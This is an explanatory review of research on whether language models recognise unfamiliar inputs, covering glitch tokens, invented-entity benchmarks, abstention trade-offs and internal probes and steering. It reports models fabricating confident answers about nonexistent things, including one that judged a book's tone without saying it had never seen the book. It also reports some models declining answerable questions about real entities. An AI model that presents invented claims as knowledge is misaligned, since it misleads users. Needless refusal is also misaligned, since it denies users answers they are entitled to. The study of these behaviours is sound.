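# Can language models recognise when an input lies outside their training experience?

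## What counts as outside a language model's training experience?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers collect a huge amount of writing, mostly from the web, and adjust the program's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well. Further training on conversations and tasks turns it into a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. People then send the chatbot some inputs that have no counterpart in the collected text, such as questions about a person who does not exist or an election held after the collecting stopped, or messages in garbled spelling. A model that recognised such inputs could warn the user, search for the answer or decline to give one.

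Researchers have tested whether language models can recognise inputs from outside their training data by questioning the models, reading their internal states and building separate detectors. Each approach needs a definition of "outside the training data", and there is no obvious one for a model trained on much of the web.

### From dog breeds to the whole web

In pretraining, the longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a text. Tokens are words, fragments of words or single characters. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An automatic procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers, usually billions of them) so that the token that did come next would have received a higher probability. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) reports that OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, a model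 with public training data, was trained on about 4.6 trillion tokens in pretraining, 34 billion in a middle stage and 1.6 billion in the last stage, which teaches the model to follow instructions. A model's training cutoff is the latest date represented in its training data.

A trained model has no list of its training documents to check a new input against, although it can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word. Each document only made small changes to the model's weights, so any ability to recognise unfamiliar input must come from the same weights that produce its answers.

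The boundary is easy to draw for an older kind of system, such as an image classifier trained to sort photographs into a hundred dog breeds. A photograph of a cat belongs to none of those classes, but the classifier will still name a breed because it has no other possible output. Such a photograph is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) in the strict sense that a survey, *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), gives for classifiers. A language model has no comparable list of classes. Its task is to continue text, and sentences about cats, tax law or an imaginary planet are all text. An earlier survey, *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023), left open what kind of data should count as OOD for a model that generates text. It also noted that most developers keep their training data secret, so an experimenter cannot be sure that a supposedly OOD test set is OOD.

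The simplest definition, text that never occurred in training, is inadequate because new text can describe familiar things. For example, a chatbot was told that an invented object called a fnurzle is pink, round, made of glass, noisy, 2.5 inches across, corrugated and sparkly, then asked what happens if somebody in a living room lets go of one. The word is new and the sentence almost certainly is too. The chatbot sensibly answered that the fnurzle would probably shatter on the floor and scatter its pieces. Glass, floors and falling objects are common in the training data, and the prompt supplied the fnurzle's properties.

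Unseen text is the normal case. Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, indexed the Pile, an open training collection of 334 billion tokens, and searched it for text from Reddit posts and scientific papers written after its collection ended. About 5% of two-token runs in the newer writing were missing from the Pile, as were 98% of ten-token runs and practically all hundred-token runs. On average, the longest match ending at a given point in the text was just under five tokens. A detector that flagged every unseen sentence would therefore flag nearly everything people write.

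Exact matching also treats a paraphrase of a famous passage as new. Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, therefore measured distance in meaning. An embedding function φ turns a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar content get similar lists, and the novelty of a passage *y* is its distance from the nearest document *d* in the training corpus *C*:

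$$\min_{d \in C} \bigl(1 - \cos(\phi(y), \phi(d))\bigr)$$

They applied this formula to text that models wrote, but it could also be applied to a prompt. The fnurzle question would presumably be close to many ordinary passages about dropped glasses. The formula does not set a cutoff between familiar and unfamiliar text, and Davydov and colleagues treat novelty as a matter of degree.

### Six senses of "outside"

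Whether an input is unfamiliar therefore depends on what it is compared with. Six comparisons matter for the experiments on language models, and a result for one may not hold for another.

| Sense | Example | Reference for the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen exact text | The fnurzle question | Every string in the training data |
| Unknown or invented entity | A chemist with a plausible name who never lived | The people, places and things that the training data describe |
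| Event after the cutoff | An election held last month | The period that the training data cover |
| Unfamiliar domain or language | A contract in a language with little presence on the web | The subjects and languages with ample training text |
| Corrupted surface form | A recipe with two letters swapped in every word | Ordinary spelling and layout |
| Input unlike a deployment's normal traffic | A sonnet sent to a bank's customer-service bot | The inputs that this one system usually receives |

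The fnurzle shows how similar two of these cases can be. If the prompt defines the word, it is only unseen text. If the prompt asks what a fnurzle is without defining it, the question is about an invented entity. The model cannot have learned anything about it, so a detailed description would be made up. Real but obscure things fall somewhere between the invented and the well known. A village mentioned in two documents is in the training data, but the model may learn little from two mentions. Merrill and colleagues found that the more often a sequence of tokens occurs in training, the better models predict how it ends. A model's *factual reliability* on a subject is how often its answers about that subject are correct, and it can be poor even for a name that occurs very often in the training data.

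A shift of domain or language is broader, since it may affect every sentence of the input. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that performance can drop abruptly when the input switches to a different language or to highly specialised jargon. Corrupted spelling differs from the other kinds because the content can be entirely familiar, as it would be if the recipe with swapped letters were for pancakes.

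The bank's sonnet is unusual only for the bank, since any large model has trained on thousands of sonnets. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, explicitly uses OOD to mean different from the deployment's reference inputs, and does not claim that pretraining lacked such material. One of the tests treats non-toxic conversations as the reference and toxic ones as OOD, although toxic conversation is common on the web. A detector can succeed at that task without showing anything about what was in the model's training data, so "OOD" is ambiguous unless the writer names the reference set.

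### Glitch tokens

Some tokens come close to being literally unseen in training. Developers fix a model's vocabulary, its list of possible tokens, before they train the model. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, starts from the smallest units of text and repeatedly merges pairs that often appear next to each other, so frequent strings get their own tokens. If developers build the vocabulary from different text than they use to train the model, a string can have its own token but hardly ever appear in training. The model represents each token with a list of numbers, its embedding, which training adjusts when the token occurs. Such tokens occur too rarely for their embeddings to settle, according to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026).

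Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, reported that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models, behaved erratically when a prompt contained one of a set of under-trained tokens. The simplest test for such tokens is to ask a model only to repeat a string. Willison (2025), in *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, described a search of this kind through the vocabulary of two Chinese models, which responded to the token " Nameeee" as if it were an emoji or a mathematical expression. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, reported that under-trained tokens typically make up 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary, and checked their method against token counts in OLMo's open training data.

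The problem is still being reported, including in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, according to *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's examples, a model that received "fortawesome" as a single token described a game about building forts. When the name was written "fort awesome", with a space, the same model identified the right subject, a library of icons. Tang, Qi and colleagues count almost 15% of tokens across ten models as glitches. This is far higher than Land and Bartolo's figure, but the two percentages do not measure the same thing. The *GlitchPatch* figure includes any token that the model fails to repeat, spell or count the letters of, and a model can miscount the letters of a well-trained token.

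Tang and colleagues then replaced each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same characters, without changing the models. This repaired 85% of the cases, so the problem in those cases was evidently the way the string was split into tokens rather than the string itself. In the fort-building example, the input was about as close to unseen as an input can get, yet the model fluently described the wrong thing with no sign of hesitation.

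### How researchers establish what a model has not seen

To test whether a model recognises unfamiliar inputs, an experimenter must know which inputs are unfamiliar to it. Companies keep the training data of commercial models secret, so experimenters mostly have to guess, but researchers have found several ways around this problem.

Publication date is the most common criterion for what lies outside a model's training. Developers usually announce a training cutoff, and *LUNA* (2023), an early framework for analysing language models, describes the practice of collecting test material published afterwards. However, *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's effective cutoff for a particular source, such as Wikipedia, can differ sharply from the announced one, partly because newer web crawls contain a good deal of older text and partly because developers fail to remove duplicates cleanly. *LLMLagBench*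 (2025) compared three dates for each of a range of models. For Claude Sonnet 4, the developer gave January 2025, the model's output indicated April 2024, and the benchmark's measurement identified two dates, February 2023 and December 2024. Events well after the announced date are a safer choice, but they no longer work as a test once a newer model has trained on them.

A *fabricated entity* is an invented but plausible name. Using one avoids the dating problem and works on any model, even if its training data is secret. But an invented name such as "Dr Helena Marwick" is made of familiar parts and may happen to belong to a real person. Names generated by a single method may also share a style that a detector can use to tell them from real ones. Some researchers instead search a corpus for plausible concepts that it does not contain.

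That last approach requires an open corpus, as does the most direct check, looking the input up. OLMoTrace searches the full training data of the OLMo models, 3.2 billion documents for the largest of them, and takes about four and a half seconds for a response of typical length. It is fast because it sorts every suffix of the corpus alphabetically in advance, so it only has to find a query's place in that order. Liu and colleagues stress that the search finds only verbatim matches, and that a match does not show that the document caused the model's output. An empty result is equally weak evidence that the idea was absent, because few ten-token runs recur at all. Setting documents aside before training does not guarantee that their text is absent from the training data either. When Merrill and colleagues looked up documents from the Pile's own held-out portion, a quarter of them shared a run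 of fifty tokens with the training portion, and for 2.4% the shared run covered all of the thousand tokens examined.

The surest way to know that an input lies outside a model's training experience is to control its training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, describes how O'Brien and colleagues removed knowledge related to biological hazards by training three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of a corpus, 550 billion tokens each. Such control is expensive at that size, so most experiments of this kind use much smaller models. For instance, if a model is trained only on stories without typing errors, any typing error is certainly new to it. But these small models differ from the systems people use, and a finding about a tiny model trained on children's stories may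 not hold for GPT-6.

### Looking inside the model

A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. At every layer it represents the token by a list of numbers, often several thousand of them, called the *hidden state*. Each layer adds its results to the list it received, and the running total is the *residual stream*. In symbols, with $h_\ell$ for the hidden state after layer $\ell$,

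$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{(attention output)} + \text{(MLP output)}$$

where attention brings in information from other tokens, and the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the information at each token separately and seems to retrieve many stored facts. By the last token of a name, the hidden state can therefore hold whatever the model has pulled together about the name as a whole. If the model carries a sign that the name is new, this is a natural place to look.

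A *probe* is a small classifier that takes a model's hidden state, a list of numbers, as its input. For example, an experimenter runs a thousand questions about real people and a thousand about invented ones through the model and records a hidden state for each. The experimenter then fits a weight for every number in the list so that the weighted sum is high for invented people and low for real ones, and tests whether the same weights sort names that were not used in the fitting. A powerful enough probe can find patterns in noise, so Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes and a control in which the labels are random. If the probe does nearly as well on random labels, its success on the correct labels is little evidence that the hidden states distinguish real people from invented ones. The control does not catch every fault, because a probe may have learned to detect the length of a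 name if the invented names are longer than the real ones.

A probe finds only what its trainer labelled. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands, and its training penalises two things, error in rebuilding the hidden state and the total activity of the features:

$$\lVert h - D(z) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

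Here $z$ lists the activity of each feature, $D$ turns the features back into a hidden state, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favours having few active features. A researcher then looks at the texts that activate a feature and names it, such as "unknown person", based on their interpretation of those texts. Barez and colleagues report that in a poorly tuned SAE 10% to 50% of features may almost never activate, that a specific feature can absorb cases belonging to a general one, and that the features found can change with the random starting point.

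### Scoring a detector

Probes give each input a score. So do *external detectors*, which are scoring rules outside the model's own answer that rank inputs by how unusual they are compared with a reference set. Researchers usually evaluate these scores by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half.

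A detector might give three unfamiliar inputs scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three familiar ones scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Matching each unfamiliar input with each familiar one makes nine pairs. The unfamiliar input scores higher in eight of them, all except 0.4 against 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. A value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank familiar inputs as stranger than unfamiliar ones.

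The AUROC doesn't determine what threshold to use. In this example, a threshold of 0.6 produces one *missed flag* (the unfamiliar input at 0.4) and no *false flags*. Lowering it to 0.35 catches all three unfamiliar inputs but wrongly flags the familiar one at 0.5. When unfamiliar inputs are rare, a threshold this low can produce far more false flags than correct ones. If 10 inputs in 1,000 are unfamiliar, and the detector flags all of them and a third of the rest, the user sees 330 false flags and 10 correct ones, with the AUROC unchanged.

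When a model's answers include a confidence level, in words or numbers, we can also measure *calibration*, which is how closely that confidence matches the actual rate of correct answers. Of all the answers a model marks "80% sure", about 80% should be right. A model can rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a model that marked every right answer "99% sure" and every wrong answer "98% sure" would separate the two perfectly, but its numbers would badly mislead anyone who took them at face value.

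### Three questions

When a user asks for the biography of a chemist who never existed, researchers can test whether the model contains information that the name is new, whether that information affects its response, and whether it reports that information. People often cite experiments on one of these questions as evidence about another.

If a probe can use a model's hidden states to tell invented names from real ones, without relying on length or style, then those states contain a *familiarity signal*. But the model may not use this signal. Barez and colleagues point out that a hidden state can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. To learn whether the model acts on the signal, researchers have to intervene on it. They can erase the direction that the probe found, or add more of it (called steering), and see whether the model now invents a biography where it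 previously declined to give one. A change in behaviour is evidence that the direction matters, but a lack of change is harder to interpret because the model may hold the same information in several places.

Reporting concerns the model's output. The model may give a *self-report* ("I don't recognise this person"), attach a confidence to its answer, or *abstain* by declining to answer or saying that it does not know. None of these proves that a familiarity signal produced the output. For example, a model trained to decline every question about private individuals would correctly decline to answer about the invented chemist without any information about the name.

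In the opposite mismatch, a model holds information internally that never reaches its output. *Inside-Out* (2025) measured a similar gap on ordinary factual questions. It compared how well three models ranked correct answers above wrong ones, using scores read from their internal states and scores taken from their outputs. The internal scores did better in all three models, by an average of 40% in relative terms. The study tested facts the models had at least partly learned, so it doesn't show how large the gap is for things they have never encountered.

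## Do models say so when asked about something they have never met?

The early experiments on self-report used ordinary questions. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to estimate from a question alone how likely they were to know the answer. The estimates were informative, but less well calibrated on kinds of question that training had not included. A year later Yin and colleagues mixed answerable questions with ones that have no settled answer, such as philosophical puzzles, and found that models were worse than people at recognising the unanswerable ones.

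Asking models about invented things tests how they handle unfamiliar input more directly than either experiment did. Both experiments could involve familiar subjects, because a model can be wrong about something common in its training data, and people have written about free will for centuries without settling whether it exists.

### Sixty thousand invented things

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, invented 62,411 terms and names. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms, most of them medical, and 25,510 are names of events, creative works and places. To invent a term, they replaced half the words of a real one, sometimes with a word spliced together from two others. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", where "entermolecule" joins the front of "enteric" to the back of "macromolecule". To invent a name, they took a phrase that recurs in a list of names of one kind, such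 as "Battle for", and attached a rarer word from the same list, which gave "Battle for Wagner".

They then searched Dolma, an open collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens, for each candidate in four patterns of capital letters, and threw out any that appeared. This is a strict filter, but Dolma stops in 2023 and is not the training data of most of the models they tested. A phrase that nobody has written can also have an obvious meaning, as with the invented term "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflamed skin, so a model that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to the drug has made a sensible guess, as the chatbot did with the fnurzle. Jung and Gonen count that answer as a fabrication unless the model hedges it enough.

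Some of the questions ask whether the concept exists. Others assume it exists and ask what it means, when it began or where it happened. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, classified each response as abstaining or not. Four people labelled 120 of the responses as a check, and Gemini's labels agreed with theirs about as well as theirs agreed with one another. The *hallucination rate* is the share of responses that do not abstain. Because every concept is invented, it measures how often models fail to flag a concept they have never met.

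Jung and Gonen tested 21 models. Six small ones, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered questions about the whole collection, and the others answered questions about samples of roughly a thousand concepts. The six small models fabricated as follows, in per cent of responses:

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 |
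| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 |

Gemma 3 raises both averages considerably. Without it, the fabrication rate falls from 16.2% to about 10% for questions about existence and from 33.4% to about 23% for questions about meaning. But all six models fabricated more often when asked what a thing means than when asked whether it exists.

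The gap is far wider in GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. At its low reasoning setting, it treated only 4.7% of the invented entities as real when asked whether they existed, but fabricated an answer in 80.4% of cases when asked where they were or took place. Both figures come from the same 1,200 names, so for at least about three-quarters of them, the model did not treat the entity as real in one conversation but made up a location for it in another. Unfamiliarity with the names can't explain this difference, because only the question changed. Asking where something is presupposes that it exists, which encourages an answer from a model whose training tends to reward guessing.

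### Bigger, more thoughtful and more specialised models

Larger models did not consistently fabricate less when asked what an invented entity was. In the Qwen 3 family, the 1.7-billion-parameter model fabricated an answer in 31% of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model in 10%, and the 32-billion-parameter model in 24%. In the Llama family, fabrication rose with size, from 26% of the terms for the 8-billion-parameter model to 51% for the 70-billion-parameter model. Perhaps larger models are better at composing something plausible from the parts of a phrase, though Jung and Gonen did not test that explanation.

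Jung and Gonen also conclude from PhantomBench that reasoning models hallucinate more. This agrees with the results of AbstentionBench, a collection of many kinds of unanswerable question, on which Kirichenko and colleagues found that training a model to reason made it worse at abstaining. The evidence from PhantomBench is weaker because it does not compare reasoning models with versions of the same models that lack the reasoning training. Also, Gemma 3, which Jung and Gonen do not class as a reasoning model, did worse than both of the models they class as reasoning models.

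They also found that GPT-OSS fabricated less at a medium reasoning setting than at a low one. This result needs even more caution because the rates cover only responses that reached a final answer. At the medium setting, the model often ran out of space while still reasoning, and it finished only 25% of its responses to questions about where a term came from. If the hardest cases took the longest reasoning, they were more likely to be left out, which may explain part of the improvement.

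Specialised training had no consistent effect on how often models fabricated answers. MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, fabricated answers about invented medical terms in 47% of cases, compared with 90% for the general model of the same size. BioMistral, a biomedical version of Mistral, did so in 76% of cases, compared with 67% for the original. SaulLM, a legal version of Mistral, fabricated answers about invented legal terms in 90% of cases, compared with 64% for the original.

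### What counts as admitting ignorance

The judge in PhantomBench counted a response as abstention if the model said it did not know the term, suggested that the user had misspelled something, asked for context or guessed at the meaning from the parts of the word. Jung and Gonen read 64 of these abstentions and found that 17% contained false or invented information about something related. Qwen 3 8B correctly doubted that there had been a "Delta Air train crash", but then described a 2017 derailment near Atlanta's airport that grounded a Delta plane, which Jung and Gonen mark as invented.

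"I don't know of it" and "it does not exist" are also different answers, and a test built from invented things cannot penalise the second, because it is true. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that gives models retrieved documents to work from, scores the two separately. Some of its questions are about things that appeared after the documents were collected. A model that denies such a thing exists has inferred too much from its own lack of information, and *DeclineCraft* does not count the denial as an abstention. AbstentionBench similarly expects models to acknowledge their training cutoff when asked questions whose answers changed after it. By this standard, some of the correct responses in PhantomBench were correct by luck, since a model that habitually denies the existence of whatever it does not recognise would do well on invented festivals but badly on small real ones.

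### Declining what one knows

A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on invented concepts. Jung and Gonen therefore also asked the models the same kinds of question about real concepts that occur at least 500 times in Dolma. Many of the models abstained much more on the invented concepts than on the common ones, so they distinguished between the two to some degree. But the three that abstained most on invented concepts, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones. Their good record therefore seems to come partly from a general reluctance to answer.

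Some of those abstentions on real concepts, however, were reasonable replies to questions that have no good answer, such as which city a branch of chemistry is in. A model that replies that the concept has no particular location has recognised the concept, but the judge counts the reply as an abstention. Jung and Gonen found that such replies were more common for common concepts than for rare or invented ones.

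Jung and Gonen also tested real concepts that occur no more than 15 times in Dolma. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention on these rare concepts correlated at 0.76 with abstention on invented ones, compared with only 0.32 for common and invented concepts. They argue that this justifies using invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones. The result is also bad news for anyone who wants a model to tell the two apart, since a model that treats an obscure disease like a made-up one will either fabricate answers about both or decline to answer about both.

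In *KGHaluBench*, Robertson, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured abstention only on real entities. They drew entities at random from Wikidata, a public database of about 118 million items, and asked 25 models to write a 200-word overview of each, including three particular facts, such as a person's occupation, birthplace and children. An automatic filter sorted the responses into abstentions, responses that matched the entity's description, and responses that did not.

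The abstention rates ranged from almost nothing to more than half. GPT-4.1 declined 0.3% of the questions and Kimi K2 0.6%, while Claude Opus 4.1 declined 37%, Claude Sonnet 4 49% and GPT-OSS 20B 56%. Two pairs of models show what a high rate can cost. The figures below follow from the abstention and hallucination rates that Robertson and colleagues published, in per cent of all questions:

| Model | Abstained | Described the wrong thing | Described the right thing |
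|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.5 | 58.7 | 38.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 | 30.0 | 38.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.4 | 21.5 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 49.7 | 3.9 | 46.5 |

Llama described as many entities correctly as Gemma did, with about half the fabrications. Its abstentions seem to have replaced fabrications rather than correct descriptions. GPT-5 mini almost never described the wrong thing, but it also described the right thing far less often than GPT-4.1 mini. If the two models know roughly the same entities, GPT-5 mini lost nearly two correct descriptions for every wrong one it avoided.

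Robertson and colleagues never checked whether a model that abstained knew the answer. GPT-5 mini may have abstained because it knows less. It may also have recognised many of the people but declined because it could not name their children, which would be a sensible response to the question. To find out how many abstentions were false flags, the researchers would need a second run in which the same model had to answer the questions it had declined.

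### Where current models stand

The models in PhantomBench and KGHaluBench date from 2025 or earlier. For the leading models of late 2026, the fullest figures on abstention come from AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions that models answer without search. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and an abstention counts as zero. When the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the test in November 2025, even the best models gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The company later removed questions that had become too easy. On this version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports net scores a year after the launch of 54 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 48 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

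These scores combine knowledge with willingness to abstain. To separate them, Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which differs from the one in PhantomBench. It is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model failed to get right:

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

A model that declined whenever it would have been wrong would score zero. Another version of Gemini 4, called Argon, comes close at 4%, and Carbon is at 11%. Some other leading models have much higher rates. When Fable 5.1 came out in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put its rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6% for Fable 5. Opus 5's rate rose 14 points to 50% because it answered more often when uncertain, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*.

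Fable 5.1's higher rate came with more right answers. It attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right, compared with 65.4% for its predecessor. The published rates imply that its share of wrong answers also rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score (right answers minus wrong ones) did not change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model, under its other name, Mythos 5.1, describes the same change, with fewer abstentions, more right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good.

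Argon is at the other end of the trade-off, with the lowest hallucination rate but a net score outside the top three. Because it gives so few wrong answers, its net score could be that low only if it answers fewer than half of the questions correctly, compared with 68% for Fable 5.1. Argon may be unable to answer as many questions, or it may decline some that it could answer correctly. The published figures do not distinguish between these explanations.

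AA-Omniscience tests correctness. All of its questions have real answers, and a model can get one wrong even on a subject it has read about thousands of times. A low hallucination rate shows that a model declines when it would otherwise be wrong, but it doesn't show how the model would respond to a question about a festival that never took place.

Some of Anthropic's own tests come closer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of the company's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that refer to a missing attachment, prompts that call for a tool the model does not have, and questions with a false premise. Mythos Preview avoided making things up in 94% of the cases with missing attachments and 85% of the cases with missing tools. Claude Opus 4.6 had managed only 26% on missing tools and had often written out the results of commands it never ran. On false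 premises, the honesty score rose only from 76% to 80%. In the first two tests, the model has to notice a gap in the conversation in front of it. The false-premise questions, on which the model improved least, are more like the PhantomBench questions that presuppose an invented thing.

### A book that no model has read

Real texts can be unfamiliar too. One tester went to a bookshop looking for something outside the knowledge of current models and found *Doctor Fry*, Derek Winterbottom's biography of a Victorian headmaster, published in 1977 in an edition of 2,000 copies. The tester found no sign that anyone had digitised it. They told OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that they had just finished the chapter on Fry's years at Durham, and asked what it thought of Winterbottom's description of Fry's cricket.

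The model searched the web and found that Fry had played for the school in 1869 and 1870. It then called Winterbottom's assessment a little too kind and attributed this to the biographer's admiration for Fry. It never mentioned that it had not seen the book. The answers were much the same at every reasoning setting. When the tester also asked for humility and no unsupported claims, the model acknowledged at one setting that it could not see the text. At the other settings, it kept its verdict and called it tentative.

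The tester asked one model one question, with no matching question about a book it could read. The tester has also kept the passage secret to reuse it, so nobody else can check how far the answers were from what Winterbottom wrote. But the main fault does not depend on the passage, because a model that cannot open a book has no grounds for calling its tone generous, even if the guess is right.

The case also shows a limit of web search, a common remedy. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often abstain correctly on invented concepts, probably because the search finds nothing. For Fry, the search found plenty about the man but nothing from the book, and the model's account of the book included these true details, which made it more convincing.

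Models have done better on other obscure subjects. Monperrus (2026), a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, asked 29 models about his life and checked the answers himself. Several, including the GPT-5 family and Claude Sonnet 4.5, invented nothing. This is compatible with the *Doctor Fry* result, because a model can avoid inventing details about a researcher either by declining to answer or by knowing the facts, and a question about a person's life does not imply that the model has read a particular book.

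### Asking a model how novel something is

In all of these tests, the model has to volunteer that something is unfamiliar. In a small study, experimenters instead directly asked nine models, among them GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to rate the novelty of problems from 1 (mundane) to 100 (entirely outside existing human knowledge). Five of the problems were trivial, such as finding the best strategy for tic-tac-toe, five were difficult science questions from a published exam, and three were new variants of familiar games and puzzles. The experimenters had written these variants themselves, and models played them badly. Each model rated each problem ten times, and in general the models rated the new variants as somewhat more novel than the other problems.

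The study doesn't provide enough evidence for the experimenters' view that this result is a sign of some internal sense of novelty in models. Its more than a thousand ratings cover only three new problems. The instructions also combined "interesting" and "novel" in one scale, so a high rating might mean only that a puzzle seemed interesting. And the description of Battleship with altered rules makes the changes obvious, so a reader who had never heard of training data could rate it as more novel than tic-tac-toe.

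The ratings did not carry over into behaviour either. Although the models rated these problems higher when asked, they gave no warning when asked to play. The experimenters report that the models play the new games without hesitation, explain the best strategy with confidence and write programs that are supposed to play perfectly, but do all three badly.

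## Do a model's internal states register unfamiliar names?

A model that describes an invented person without expressing doubt may still process the name differently from a famous one. Researchers who have a model's weights can check this by recording its hidden states while it reads each kind of name. Most of this work uses open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, since companies rarely let outsiders see the hidden states of commercial models.

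### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a difference in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete sentences about them, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Because all of these entities are real, those labelled unknown may well occur in the training data, and the label means only that the model could not supply the facts about them.

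They then applied ready-made sparse autoencoders to the hidden state at the last token of each name. For each feature $j$, they compared how often it was active on the two groups:

$$s_j = f_j^{\text{unknown}} - f_j^{\text{known}}$$

Here $f_j$ is the share of names in a group that activate the feature. A feature active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.85 for players. Such a feature might still fail to separate unknown songs from known ones, so Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of entity and chose the top one. They found a known-entity feature in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens.

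The best features were in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, which has 26 layers, the selected known-entity feature was at layer 13 and the unknown-entity feature at layer 15. The unknown-entity feature was active on "Wilson Brown", a basketball player who does not exist, and on the altered titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". All the words in these names are common, so rare words cannot explain the activity. The feature was also active on about half of a set of songs released after the model's training.

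The feature probably does not just mark tokens that the model found hard to predict, because predictability explains very little of its activity. Ferrando and colleagues compared each feature's activity on ordinary web text with the probability the model had given to the token. The correlations were at most 0.07 in all three models they tested.

### Steering a model into refusing or inventing

These features show that the hidden state contains the distinction, as a successful probe would. To find out whether the distinction can change the model's answers, Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of Gemma 2. Each feature has a direction $d_j$, the list of numbers that the autoencoder uses to write that feature back into a hidden state. They added a multiple of it to the hidden state $x$:

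$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d_j$$

They did this at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message, with $\alpha$ set to about twice the length of the hidden state.

Adding the unknown-entity direction made the 2-billion-parameter model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-entity direction reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to describe. In another test, editing the weights so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-entity direction sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama the known-entity direction did not reduce refusals.

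The autoencoders were trained on the base model, which had not had the chat training that teaches Gemma to decline. Ferrando and colleagues therefore suggest that chat training used a distinction already present in the base model.

The effect depends on the steering strength, $\alpha$. Without steering, the model answered that Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to it, was born in Berlin. At $\alpha = 200$, it replied that it had no access to personal details like birthplaces, and at 400 that it could find no information about him. At 500, which is still within the range used in the main tests, it called him a professional soccer player.

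They also proposed how the features might affect recall. Each layer divides its attention among several heads. When a model completes a sentence about a known player, early heads gather the name into its last token, and later heads extract attributes from that token and move them to where the answer begins. One such later head, given "Kawhi Leonard", promotes words such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity direction reduced their attention to a known name, and adding the known-entity direction increased it. An active unknown-entity feature might therefore stop the model from retrieving attributes. The evidence is weaker for Gemma 2 9B, in which only one of ten random features lowered attention significantly less than the top unknown-entity feature did.

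Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no." The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering moved the answer slightly in the expected direction.

### Smaller pushes

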